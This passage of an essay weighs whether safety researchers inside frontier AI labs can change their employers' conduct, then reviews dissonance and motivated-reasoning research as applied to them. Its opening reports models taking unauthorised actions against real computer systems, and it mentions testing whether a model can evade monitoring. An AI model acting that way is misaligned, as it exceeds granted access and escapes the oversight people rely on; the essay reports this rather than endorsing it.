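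The letter was barely a confrontation. The signatories made their request to the government and threatened nothing. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours. It may have helped by showing thousands of people that their colleagues shared their worries, but it is weak evidence that staff can change their leaders' minds, because some of those leaders signed it.

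In August, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused some of its own for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, quotes Roon, a pseudonymous commentator whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, asking whether this was a success for the letter. In a later article, she says the pauses were partly a response to it. But both companies had just discovered that their models had taken unauthorised actions against real computer systems, the same incidents that prompted the letter, and would have had good reason to pause without it. OpenAI also began training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

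Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams and assigned pretraining researchers to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work. The change was substantial, although more of it concerned security than alignment. Nolan dates the start of the engineers' move to April, so a letter published in July can't have caused it.

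In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to having embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. He gave two reasons there for slowing down, and neither was pressure from staff. He made the commitment within days of Coxon's resignation and his colleagues' public support for it. The timing suggests that staff pressure may have contributed, but companies don't usually develop a plan like that in a few days.

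On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. Altman had promised the same for OpenAI after Amodei's commitment, so the pressure on OpenAI seems to have come more from a rival than from staff. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judges that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Apollo's part is a pilot in which six people work inside OpenAI for four months with limited access. Apollo secured the right to explain those limits publicly.

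METR is one of the four. The dismissed researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR or to narrow what auditors could see. The first hasn't happened, and the second is harder to judge. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators get too little access or their findings have little influence on decisions.

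The delayed training run is the best candidate for a costly safety decision. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had forced the delay. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable.

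Many Anthropic employees had said they wanted to slow down, so they may well have contributed to the delay. But protecting the weights from theft is also good business, and Lotz doesn't say who proposed the delay. Somebody at Anthropic knows whether the idea came from a safety researcher or an executive worried about spies, and that person's account would be better evidence than any inference from dates.

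The clearest sign of staff changing an executive's plans comes from politics. Curi reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group after some of the company's researchers openly criticised it. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to backing a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. Their influence is easier to see here because they wanted something that management had been working against. But OpenAI says its positions follow from what it observes in its own technology, and people close to the companies told Curi that executives were also adapting to a political backlash.

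These cases suggest that insiders can change what a company does when its executives are already under pressure from incidents, politicians or rivals. There is much less evidence that staff can get a company to make a large sacrifice without other pressure to do so. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs predictable pacing that others can verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

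### Rogero's case against joining

Joe Rogero argued in 2025 that nobody should work at a frontier lab. He thinks these companies mainly produce research that brings superhuman AI closer, that none is on track to make it safe, and that most of their safety work enables or excuses further scaling. For example, training chatbots on human feedback was an advance in alignment, but it also made them far easier to sell.

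Anyone who hopes to steer a lab, he says, would have to win an influential position, avoid adopting the company's outlook, push against its economic interests, and survive the backlash long enough to make a difference. Others have tried, and he thinks the incentives were too strong for them. He credits the labs with important alignment research but doubts that one more researcher would change much.

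He is more sympathetic to having someone inside who could sound the alarm, but sees three difficulties. Companies will probably share the most important information only with senior people, not new recruits. An employee can usually blow the whistle only once, which encourages her to wait for a better moment. This is a form of Thomson's trap that can catch even someone determined to speak. And there may never be a single piece of evidence that would convince outsiders, because the companies' ordinary behaviour is already alarming enough to anyone who is worried.

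One reply from defenders of lab work is that companies mind delays much more than sharing resources. A capabilities team will resent a safety review that holds up its release, but may hardly notice if 5 percent of the company's computing power goes to alignment researchers. If so, safety staff can get a lot done without having to win internal disputes. This is plausible for research. But defenders who argue this way concede that the company won't slow down for safety staff, and the Superalignment team found that it couldn't count even on its computing power.

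Another reply is that staff needn't believe in everything their employer does. Someone with firm views can openly disagree with the company and still do useful work there, and people who find this hard shouldn't take the job. This advice is sensible, but people may misjudge whether they can do this.

Working inside may also be the best option even if it is unlikely to succeed, provided that campaigning from outside is even less likely to. Rogero would disagree, because he thinks politicians are privately worried and the public favours regulation. Events since then have partly supported him, but some of those events were lab employees warning the public and signing letters.

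His case is strongest against joining as a junior employee. It applies less well to people who already have the seniority and access he says a newcomer would lack, though he advises them to leave too. The alternatives he recommends include METR and Apollo, which now have teams working inside the labs. This makes his advice more attractive, since people can get some access without taking a lab's salary or shares. It is also weak evidence against his claim that the incentives have already won.

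### Testing "I am saving my influence"

A safety researcher who rarely objects to anything may say that she is saving her influence for when it matters. This is hard to refute, because someone who is saving her influence behaves much like someone who has given up. The researcher can always say that the important decision is still to come. She can conclude from losing an argument that she needs to build more trust first, and take a small win as proof that her approach works.

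Saving influence can still be wise, because colleagues stop listening to someone who treats every decision as an emergency. But she could lose her influence before she uses it. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance each year that a reorganisation, a new manager or a dismissal will end it. The chance that she still has it after three years is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent, so waiting that long makes sense only if she expects to do roughly twice as much good with it then. She might, if a promotion would give her a part in release decisions. But the Superalignment team lasted less than a year, and anyone who shares Christiano's estimate of a 15 percent risk of catastrophic loss of control within three years can't assume there will be plenty of time.

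She can make the claim testable by saying what she is saving her influence for. "I'll speak up when it's serious" isn't enough. "I'll object if the company plans to release a model before we finish testing whether it can evade monitoring" is much better, because she will know when the moment has come and a friend can ask her what she did. (This is different from an exit condition, since she may object, lose and reasonably stay.)

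It would also help to keep a record of her requests. Before each one, she could write down what she thinks managers would do if she said nothing, and afterwards what they did. If they agree to every request but were going to do those things anyway, she hasn't influenced them. She also has little influence to lose by leaving if they refuse everything.

Finally, she can look at colleagues who have already used some of their influence, for example by objecting to a release. If they are still invited to the meetings, she has less reason to stay quiet than she thought. If they aren't, her caution may be justified, but she has also learned how the company is likely to treat her when she speaks up.

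## How cognitive dissonance leads people to justify what they do

In *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957), the American social psychologist Leon Festinger argued that people find it unpleasant to hold thoughts that clash, much as they find hunger unpleasant, and that they change what they do or believe to relieve the feeling. A safety researcher usually wants to have influence at her company, so signs that she has none can cause this discomfort.

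### How the theory works

Festinger used the word "cognition" for anything a person knows or believes, including about their own behaviour. Two cognitions are dissonant if one would lead a person to expect the opposite of the other, as with "smoking causes cancer" and "I smoke". They are consonant if they fit together, as with "smoking relaxes me" and "I smoke". Most pairs of cognitions are unrelated.

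How bad the clash feels depends on how important the cognitions are and how many others support each side. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, put this as a ratio. (This Carlsmith was a psychologist, not the philosopher who joined Anthropic.) If D is the sum of everything that clashes with a particular cognition and C is the sum of everything that fits it, the dissonance depends on:

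D / (D + C)

Take a researcher's knowledge that she works at a frontier AI company. Suppose her belief that the technology could kill everyone counts 6 against it, and her enjoyment of the work counts 2 in its favour. (These numbers are invented, since nobody can measure such things precisely.) The ratio is 6/8, or 0.75, and she can reduce the dissonance in four ways:

- She can change her conduct, most simply by resigning.
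- She can change a belief. If she comes to think the risk is small, so that it counts only 2, the ratio falls to 2/4, or 0.5.
- She can add a supporting belief. If "my replacement would be less careful" counts 4, the ratio is 6/12, which is also 0.5.
- She can play the matter down, which psychologists call trivialising. If she decides that one person's choice of job isn't a great moral question, the 6 might shrink to 3, and the ratio to 0.6.

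Festinger thought people usually reduce dissonance by changing whichever belief or behavior is easiest to change. Resigning is hard for an employee who would lose her career and friends. Lowering her estimate of the risk is also hard if she has published it, or if her colleagues discuss the risk every day. Changing her belief about what would have happened without her is much easier, because nobody can check it. On this theory, self-justification at AI companies should mostly be about counterfactual impact. Most public arguments for staying are also about counterfactual impact, but honest people would argue about it too.

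### Dissonance and self-image

Festinger's former student Elliot Aronson thought that dissonance is strongest when people's conduct clashes with their view of themselves, which for most people is that they are decent and sensible. In his view, a worried employee would feel dissonance mainly because she believes she is a decent and careful person. Someone with a low opinion of herself would have less to justify.

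Claude Steele proposed in the 1980s that people mostly want to feel good about themselves overall, so they can leave a particular inconsistency unresolved if something else reassures them. In one of his experiments, science and business students chose between two record albums they had rated about equally. After such a choice, people often rate the option they chose higher and the one they rejected lower. Science students who had put on a white lab coat didn't do this, but the coat made no difference to the business students. Steele argued that the coat reminded the science students of something they valued in themselves.

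The two versions can make opposite predictions about a researcher who is proud of her principles. Aronson would expect her to feel worse about helping a dangerous project, because it falls further short of her standards. Steele would expect her to cope better, because she can think about her other good qualities. If Steele is right, mentoring students at weekends could make her more comfortable with her job without making the job any better.

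Joel Cooper and Russell Fazio suggested in 1984 that people feel dissonance mainly when they freely do something whose bad effects they could have foreseen. Their account fits worried safety staff well, since some of them have publicly described the bad effects.

### A dollar for a lie

In the best-known test of the theory, Festinger and Carlsmith had male students at Stanford spend half an hour putting 12 spools on a tray, emptying it and filling it again, then another half hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. Afterwards, the experimenter told some of them that his assistant hadn't turned up, and offered them either $1 or $20 (more than $200 today) to tell the next participant that the tasks had been fun. That participant was really a young woman working for the experimenters.

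An interviewer who didn't know how much each student had been paid then asked the students to rate how enjoyable the tasks were, from −5 to +5. Those who hadn't told the lie gave an average rating of −0.45. Those who had been paid $20 averaged −0.05, hardly any different, but those who had been paid only $1 averaged +1.35. Each group had 20 students.

Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $20 was a good enough reason to tell a small lie. A student who had lied for $1 had no such excuse, so he felt more dissonance and reduced it by deciding that the pegs had been quite interesting. The experimenters also checked whether the $1 students had instead persuaded themselves by arguing harder. Independent raters judged recordings of the conversations and found the $20 students, if anything, slightly more convincing.

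The students had also heard that the lie was necessary for the experiment. Those in the $1 group rated the experiment's scientific importance higher than those in the $20 group did, as if they had added a belief to justify the lie. This is closer to what people suspect of safety staff than coming to enjoy the peg task is, but the evidence is weak because the difference fell short of statistical significance and the $1 group was not clearly different from the students who hadn't lied.

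The main result may also be exaggerated, because Festinger and Carlsmith discarded the data of 11 students, seven of whom had been offered $1 and four $20. Most of them had become suspicious, refused the money or told the woman the truth. These students were probably among the least likely to talk themselves into liking the tasks, and the $1 group lost more of them.

### Effort and choice

Aronson and Judson Mills (1959) tested whether people value something more if they have suffered for it. They invited 63 college women to join a discussion group about sex. A third of them first had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to a male experimenter, a third read milder words, and the rest read nothing. All of them then listened to a recording of the group having a deliberately dull conversation about the sexual behaviour of animals. The women who had read the obscene material gave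 the discussion an average total score of 97.6, compared with 81.8 among those who had read the milder words and 80.2 among those who had read nothing.

An article from the Association for Psychological Science sums up the women's problem with an imagined question, "I'm smart, so how did I end up in this stupid group?" This is Aronson's version of the theory, in which having made a bad choice threatens their self-image. In 1966, Harold Gerard and Grover Mathewson got a similar result using electric shocks instead of obscene passages, which made it less likely that the women had just found the passages exciting.

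Jack Brehm (1956) asked 225 women to rate eight household products, such as a toaster and a radio, and then let most of them choose one of two to take home. When they rated the products again, they tended to like the chosen one more and the rejected one less than before. The gap between the two ratings grew most when the women had first rated the products similarly, which is when people have most reason to wonder whether they chose wrongly.

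M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that this pattern can appear even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a woman's accurate ratings would be 6 for the toaster and 4 for the radio, but she is a little careless at first and gives both a 5. She chooses the toaster because she prefers it. If she rates them more accurately the second time, she gives them 6 and 4, so her ratings are now two points apart even though her preference is the same. Her choice revealed a preference that her first ratings had missed.

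Chen and Risen tested this by having some people rate everything twice before choosing. The gap between the options still tended to widen in favor of the one they later chose, though the choice couldn't have caused this. In 2021, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman combined more than 40 newer studies designed to remove this problem and still found that choosing moderately changes preferences. So the effect seems to be real, although the older experiments couldn't establish it.

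The objection applies to AI companies. If people who joined Anthropic have a higher opinion of it than people who turned it down, they may have persuaded themselves after joining, or they may have held that opinion all along. A survey of current staff can't show which explanation is right.

### The largest test

After the 1960s, most researchers stopped varying how much they paid people and instead varied people's freedom to refuse. They asked students to write an essay against their own opinion, telling some to write it and reminding others that they could say no. Students who felt free to refuse had nobody else to blame for the essay, so researchers expected them to change their opinion more.

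Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. At most of the laboratories, the topic was a rise in tuition fees, which students disliked. One group had to list arguments for the rise. A second group listed the same kind of arguments after being told that doing so was completely up to them. A third group, also free to refuse, wrote about other university policies.

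| Average answer | Told to argue for the policy | Chose to argue for it | Chose to write about something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to refuse (1 to 9) | 4.44 | 6.50 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.66 | 2.60 | 2.14 |
| Increase in support since an earlier survey | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.66 | 2.61 | 1.89 |

Arguing for the policy made the students' opinions of it only about half a point more favorable, and on average they still opposed it. Being free to refuse made no difference to their opinions.

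Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, who defend dissonance theory, objected that even the students who had to write the arguments felt moderately free, so both groups may have experienced dissonance. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied that nine earlier studies had reported even more freedom in their low-choice groups, and the researchers had still counted the results as support for the theory. The comparison would indeed be cleaner if the students who had to write the arguments had felt forced. But the two groups differed by two points in how free they felt and hardly at all in their opinions.

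Sleegers and colleagues also found that the earlier experiments were small. In about a hundred studies of this kind, the average group had fewer than 17 people, but detecting an effect of typical size would take about 86. One of Steele's studies of self-affirmation had 24 people in four groups. Small studies often miss real effects, and when journals mostly publish the successes, the published effects are far too large. The 1983 experiment that the 39 laboratories took as their model had ten people per group and reported an effect several times larger than usual in social psychology.

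It isn't clear what caused the half-point change. The students who argued against their own view did feel more conflicted, as Festinger would have expected, but they may also have persuaded themselves by thinking of good arguments. Among those who chose to write, the most uncomfortable ended up less favourable to the policy. This is some evidence against the idea that discomfort pushes people to change their minds, although the students who hated the policy most may have felt worst and changed their views least. Vaidis and colleagues warn against reading too much into this result, because they didn't design the study to test the role of feelings.

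### The flying saucer group

The most famous evidence for the theory came from outside the laboratory. In 1954, Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, predicted that a great flood would come on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. Festinger and two colleagues, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, joined the group under false pretences. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that when neither the flood nor the saucers came, the committed believers kept their faith and began eagerly seeking converts.

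*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) argues from Festinger's newly unsealed papers that this account is mostly false. The group had been looking for converts for months before the prophecy failed. Martin believed aliens had told her to spread the news, and her follower Charles Laughead had written to magazines and was planning a book of her teachings. The group broke up soon after the prophecy failed, and Martin told a flying saucer magazine that she hadn't really expected the aliens to pick her up physically.

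The researchers also interfered. The group regarded Riecken as an important spiritual figure and called him Brother Henry. On the night the saucers failed to arrive, he expressed doubts, went outside with Laughead and came back announcing that his faith had returned. Martin cheered up and wrote down a new message that the flood had been called off because the group had spread so much light. Even this brief recovery is therefore poor evidence of what believers do when left to themselves. Kelly accepts that some members kept their beliefs for several days, and found no record that Laughead or his wife ever formally took anything back.

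After *The New Yorker* questioned the theory in 2025, Eddie Harmon-Jones published a defence. In a passage reproduced in *cognitive dissonance and journalism*, he says that Festinger never claimed beliefs always grow stronger after a failed prediction, and that the 1956 book set out five conditions for this to happen. He also points to many other studies. This fairly answers anyone who thinks the saucer case refutes the whole theory. But the case can no longer support the theory either, and it is probably a poor example for people who compare worried AI researchers to a doomsday cult.

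Harmon-Jones also complained that the journalist had left out two experts' criticisms, and wrote that this selective avoidance was "consistent with dissonance theory predictions". That may be so, but the journalist may also have been short of space. People can very easily use dissonance theory to explain why others disagree with them, even when there are other plausible explanations.

### What high pay predicts

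The classic form of dissonance theory predicts that high pay makes safety staff less likely to believe in their work, the opposite of what critics often suppose. A large salary is a strong reason to do a job, so it adds to C in the ratio, just as "my replacement would be less careful" does. Someone who can tell herself "I do it for the money" has less need to believe that she is saving the world. Pay may still bias people through other mechanisms, for example by giving them a stake in the company's success.

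The theory would instead predict the strongest justifications from people who gave up a lot and got little in return. Such people might include a researcher who took a pay cut to join a lab's safety team, but also an underpaid campaigner who left a good career to oppose the labs.

This prediction depends on the researcher seeing her salary as a respectable reason to do the job. A student can admit to telling a white lie for $20, but a researcher who thinks her company might kill everyone may not want to be the sort of person who helps it for $800,000 a year. On Aronson's version of the theory, the money could then increase her dissonance, because she has to justify taking the salary as well as doing the job. Giving much of it away would reduce the dissonance, and so would deciding that she would do the work for less.

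The evidence is also thin. The 39 laboratories varied how much freedom people had, not how much they were paid, so they didn't test the prediction about pay. In a 1967 experiment with 55 people in five groups, Darwyn Linder, Joel Cooper and Edward Jones found that smaller payments changed opinions more than larger ones when people felt free to refuse. The effect reversed when they didn't. And a single payment for a two-minute lie is very different from a salary that someone comes to rely on over several years.

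Other features of the job suggest more dissonance. Safety staff can usually leave, they have often worked for years to get where they are, and some openly say that the technology could be disastrous. Festinger's followers would expect people in this position to justify themselves vigorously. But in the largest test, freedom to refuse made no difference, and the classic study of effort had only 21 people per group. The theory alone is therefore not enough to conclude that safety staff are rationalising.

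The safest prediction is that people who argue for a position tend to move slightly towards it, whether or not they chose to argue for it. A researcher who keeps explaining to recruits, relatives and journalists why she stays is doing something similar to writing the essay about tuition fees, except that she presumably already agreed with her argument. A critic who writes every week about why the researcher should resign is doing it too. Nobody knows whether years of this add up to a large change or the effect wears off.

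The closest match to the 1959 experiment would be someone who tells the public that a model is safe while privately doubting it. Hubinger and Marks did nearly the reverse by saying publicly how dangerous they thought the technology was.

### What it would look like in safety staff

No published study appears to have tested any of this on people who work in AI safety. The table shows what each way of reducing dissonance might look like and what else could produce the same behaviour.

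| Way of reducing dissonance | What a colleague might notice | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changing conduct | She moves from pretraining to safety research, or resigns | She found work that does more good |
| Changing a belief | Her estimate of the risk falls soon after she joins | She learned something reassuring from unreleased research |
| Adding a supporting belief | She mentions a new reason for staying just after the old one fails | The new reason is true, and she hadn't needed it before |
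| Playing the matter down | She jokes about extinction and changes the subject | She has had the same conversation forty times |
| Affirming herself in other ways | She answers doubts about her job by talking about her donations | Somebody asked about her donations |

The last row comes from Steele and the others from Festinger. Zarkesh described how uncomfortable he found it to consider that his work might be doing harm, which suggests that dissonance occurs at these companies. But discomfort doesn't predict whether a person will stay or leave, and Zarkesh eventually left.

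The table also shows why the theory is hard to prove wrong. If a researcher lowers her estimate of the risk, a defender of the theory can say she has changed a belief. If she keeps it high and stays, the defender can say she must have added a belief, and if she seems cheerful without having done either, that she is playing the matter down. Sleegers and colleagues make the same complaint about the laboratory research, where defenders can explain a failed experiment by saying that people reduced their dissonance in some way nobody measured. A useful test would have to predict which route people will take. For example, researchers could predict that people who struggled most over whether to join a lab would grow more favourable to it in their first year than people who found the decision easy. They would need several ratings from before the decision to avoid the problem Chen and Risen found.

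The same study should include people who turned the job down or quit. Resigning is a voluntary and costly choice, often between two options that seemed nearly equal, so Brehm's result predicts that people will think worse of the company after they leave. Someone who gave up millions of dollars in shares has a strong motive to believe that leaving was necessary.

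## How people reason towards conclusions they want

Dissonance theory predicts that an uncomfortable researcher will change one of her beliefs, but it doesn't explain much about how she does so. She can't simply decide that her replacement would be reckless. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), Ziva Kunda, a psychologist then at Princeton, argued that people's wishes affect their beliefs through ordinary thinking, mostly by changing which facts come to mind.

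### A case that would convince someone neutral

Kunda argues that people who want to reach a conclusion try to justify it in a way that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and accept it only if they succeed. They search their memories for facts and rules that support the conclusion, and sometimes combine these into new theories. They feel objective because they don't notice that they would have recalled different facts if they had wanted the opposite conclusion. For example, a student who hopes to do well may remember her best marks, then come up with a theory of why someone with her temperament was always likely to succeed.

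In one experiment Kunda reviews, students came to believe either that extraverts do better academically or that introverts do. Those who thought introversion helped rated themselves as less extraverted than the others did, but most of them were extraverts and still described themselves that way. In a related experiment, people who had reason to admire introversion were quicker to recall times when they had behaved like introverts.

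People can more easily believe what they want to when fewer firm facts contradict it. David Dunning and colleagues found that people were more likely to rate themselves above average on vague traits, such as sensitivity, which each person can define as whatever they are good at. The tendency shrank when the researchers gave everyone a specific definition. "Careful" is at least as vague as "sensitive" when applied to an AI company. Someone at Anthropic could judge by published alignment research, while someone at Google DeepMind could judge by how early the company set up a safety team, and both could sincerely conclude that they worked for the most careful company. It would be harder for both to conclude this if they first agreed on one measure, such as how long each company tests a model before releasing it.

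People also want to be right, and this can work against the bias. Those who expected to justify their judgements to others thought harder and made several common errors less often. But Philip Tetlock found that telling people they would have to justify themselves helped only if they heard it before they saw the evidence. It made no difference if they heard it afterwards, just before giving their judgement. If the same is true of careers, a researcher who has spent two years collecting reasons to stay won't remove the resulting bias by resolving to be fair just before a debate.

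### Where a preference gets in

Suppose this researcher is deciding whether to stay. She first has to choose a question, and it is much easier to reach a comfortable answer to "Is my team's work useful?" than to "Would I do more good somewhere else?" Then she has to choose whom to ask. Her colleagues are nearby and friendly, but all of them have decided to stay.

Next, she has to judge what she hears. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich suggested that people ask "Can I believe this?" about a welcome claim and "Must I believe this?" about an unwelcome one. People can nearly always find a way to answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

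Finally, a staff member weighing whether to stay has to decide when she has heard enough. Peter Ditto and David Lopez studied this kind of decision in 1992 by telling students they were being tested for an enzyme deficiency. Each student put saliva on a test strip and waited. Some were told that the strip would change colour if they were healthy, and others that it would change if they had the deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed. The students for whom this was bad news waited longer before accepting the result, and more of them tested themselves again. People with bad results also rated the test as less accurate and thought of more unusual recent events that might have affected it.

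In another of Ditto and Lopez's experiments, people turned over cards to learn how intelligent a student was. They needed less information to reach an unfavorable conclusion about the intelligence of a student they disliked. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert, quoted in Decision Science News, wrote that they stopped after a few cards.

Stopping the search for evidence early can mislead even someone who judges each fact fairly. Suppose a safety researcher is deciding whether to stay, and each new fact she finds is equally likely to favour staying or leaving. She stops as soon as one favours staying, but resigns only if the first three all favour leaving. She will stay seven times out of eight (1 − 0.5³), even though each fact was just as likely to favour leaving. Someone who wanted to quit and followed the opposite rule would resign just as often.

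### Moral wiggle room

Some people avoid evidence altogether. In 2007, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang reported an experiment in which one student chose how to split money with another. Option A gave the chooser $6 and the other student $1, while option B gave each of them $5. When choosers could see both students' payoffs, 74 percent gave up a dollar to choose B.

In a second version, choosers still knew they would get $6 from A and $5 from B, but not what the other person would get. A coin toss had decided whether the other person's amounts were the same as before or swapped. If they were swapped, A was better for both people. Choosers could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44 percent didn't. When the two people's interests conflicted, only 37 percent chose B, the fair option. Those who clicked were as generous as people in the first version, with 75 percent choosing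 B, while everyone who hadn't clicked took the $6.

Some people may have stayed ignorant just because clicking was a nuisance. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) therefore made looking and not looking equally easy, by having people open one of two folders, and kept even the experimenters from knowing who had chosen what. The share of fair choices still fell from 78 to 22 percent, though the study had only 54 participants, half of whom made no choice. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 45 percent of 3,332 people across 14 studies stayed ignorant, but the figure ranged from 16 to 73 percent. The usual effect on behaviour also seems to be smaller than in the original experiment. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues) combined 33,603 decisions and found that the chance to stay ignorant reduced altruistic choices by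 15.6 percentage points, less than half the drop that Dana and his colleagues saw.

Not all of this ignorance is deliberate. Grossman and Hua think inattention may explain a sizeable part of it, and in one experiment far fewer people stayed ignorant when they were shown the information unless they declined it. But people readily clicked to see the information when not knowing no longer gave them an excuse.

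A safety researcher could find out how often her company has delayed a release because of a safety finding, or what happened to the projects of colleagues who left. If she has worked there for three years and never asked, she may be busy, or she may prefer not to know.

Nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is or how much one person's work changes the odds, so people can choose the estimates that support the conclusion they want. Suppose, using invented figures, that a safety researcher thinks her work removes between 0.01 and 0.05 percentage points of risk, and adds between 0.01 and 0.05 points by helping the company move faster. Her overall effect could be anywhere from 0.04 points removed to 0.04 points added. If she takes the top of the first range and the bottom of the second, she has a good case for staying. Someone who wants to leave can do the reverse, and a neutral observer would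 find every number reasonable.

Christine Exley showed in 2016 that people use uncertainty selectively. When participants had to choose between money for themselves and a lottery ticket for a charity, they treated the risk that the charity would get nothing as a strong reason to keep the money. The same risk bothered them much less when their own money wasn't at stake. Similarly, a researcher might say that the risk of extinction is too uncertain to resign over, but that her research is worth doing because it might matter enormously. Both statements can be right, but she should notice if uncertainty always favours what she is already doing.

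Sharing a decision also makes it easier to be selfish. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes another version of the experiment by Dana and his colleagues, in which two people chose at the same time and a third lost out only if both were selfish. Each was much more likely to be selfish than when choosing alone. Each may have felt less responsible because the other could also have prevented the harm. The blog's explanation is instead that nobody could single out either of them for blame, but anyone who saw the bad result could tell that both had caused it. If a release needs approval from both a safety lead and a product manager, each may likewise find it easier to say yes.

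*Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* notes that people maintain a biased belief much more easily when all their peers share it. This fits Zarkesh's experience at Anthropic, although people also share beliefs because they have seen the same evidence.

### Whether clever people are protected

Safety researchers are good at finding flaws in arguments. This skill could make them harder to fool, or it could help them argue better for what they already want to believe.

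In a 2012 study, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich described common biases to people and asked how prone they and others were to each. Most thought they were less biased than others, a pattern psychologists call the bias blind spot. People who scored higher on measures of thinking ability had slightly larger blind spots. Those who thought they were less biased than others generally did no better on tests of those biases.

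Clever people are not more biased, although journalists have sometimes drawn that conclusion from this finding. In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) ran two experiments with 1,057 people and in each found a correlation of 0.20 between ability and the blind spot, which accounts for about 4 percent of the differences in the blind spot between people. They also suspect that part of the blind spot comes from the wording of the questions. Telling participants that people tend to have a bias invites them to agree that the average person has it, but gives them no specific information about themselves.

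In the second experiment, people with higher ability were less prone to three of the six biases tested, including anchoring (letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate). Higher ability showed no sign of protecting them from self-serving bias, the closest of the six to what critics suspect in lab employees. This was a single short test with 404 people, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

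The best-known evidence that ability makes motivated reasoning worse comes from politics. Dan Kahan and colleagues gave about 1,100 Americans the results of an invented trial of a skin cream. Among patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse, compared with 107 and 21 among those who didn't. Only 75 percent of the users improved, compared with 84 percent of the untreated patients, although the cream looks effective at first. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the effect of a handgun ban on crime. People who were good with numbers usually did better, but in the gun version they did so mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate participants were the most politically divided.

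Kahan concluded that motives can guide careful analysis as well as gut reactions. He says in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that even expert scientists sometimes reason this way when they want to see an exciting result confirmed. But in a 2023 study of a large representative American sample, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. So we can't say with confidence that being good with numbers makes people more partisan, but the evidence doesn't show that it prevents partisanship either.

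Examining arguments for a living may not protect philosophers from this kind of reasoning. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers pairs of moral puzzles, for example about whether harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. The order of the puzzles changed the philosophers' verdicts about as much as it changed other people's. It also changed which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. Some seem to have chosen a principle to fit the answers they had just given, which is close to rationalising.

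Three years later, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, added a puzzle about a disease outbreak. People often prefer a plan that will save 200 out of 600 lives to one under which 400 will die, although the outcomes are identical. The philosophers were as susceptible to this as other academics. Making them wait and encouraging them to think about other ways of describing the case didn't reduce the effect.

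These studies tested the effects of order and wording, not self-interest, and participants had only minutes to think about puzzles that didn't affect them. Someone choosing a job can take months and ask for comments from friends who are likely to object. Carlsmith in effect invited such criticism by publishing his reasons. The studies mainly undermine the defence that someone who reasons about ethics professionally would have noticed bias in their own reasoning.

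### When it only looks like motivated reasoning

Much of the evidence for motivated reasoning has another explanation. People may reject a claim because it conflicts with what they already have reason to believe. Psychologists raised this objection in the 1970s, as Kunda recounts, and Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and Rand renewed it in 2020 for research on politics. Democrats and Republicans differ both in what they want to be true and in what they believe, so comparing their reactions to the same evidence doesn't easily show which difference is responsible.

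Two people can even disagree rationally about whether a study is any good. Suppose a paper reports that a new safety method works. Before reading it, Ann thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the method works and Ben thinks there is a 20 percent chance. Both give the paper a 50 percent chance of being sound. A sound paper gets the answer right, and a worthless one reports success half the time regardless. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, if *p* is the reader's initial belief that the method works:

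chance that the paper is sound = 0.5*p* / (0.5*p* + 0.25)

Ann's trust in the paper is now about 62 percent and Ben's is about 29 percent, so Ben could reasonably look for its mistakes. They differ even though neither of them wanted a particular answer. Both should still become more confident in the method, Ann going from 80 to 92 percent and Ben from 20 to 43. If Ben reads several such papers by independent teams and his confidence doesn't change at all, his initial doubt no longer justifies that.

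The objection applies to Ditto and Lopez's saliva test. Most students are healthy and know it, so a bad result is surprising and worth checking again. The objection even applies to the extraversion study. Princeton students have done well academically, so learning that introverts tend to do well gives them slightly more reason to think they are introverts.

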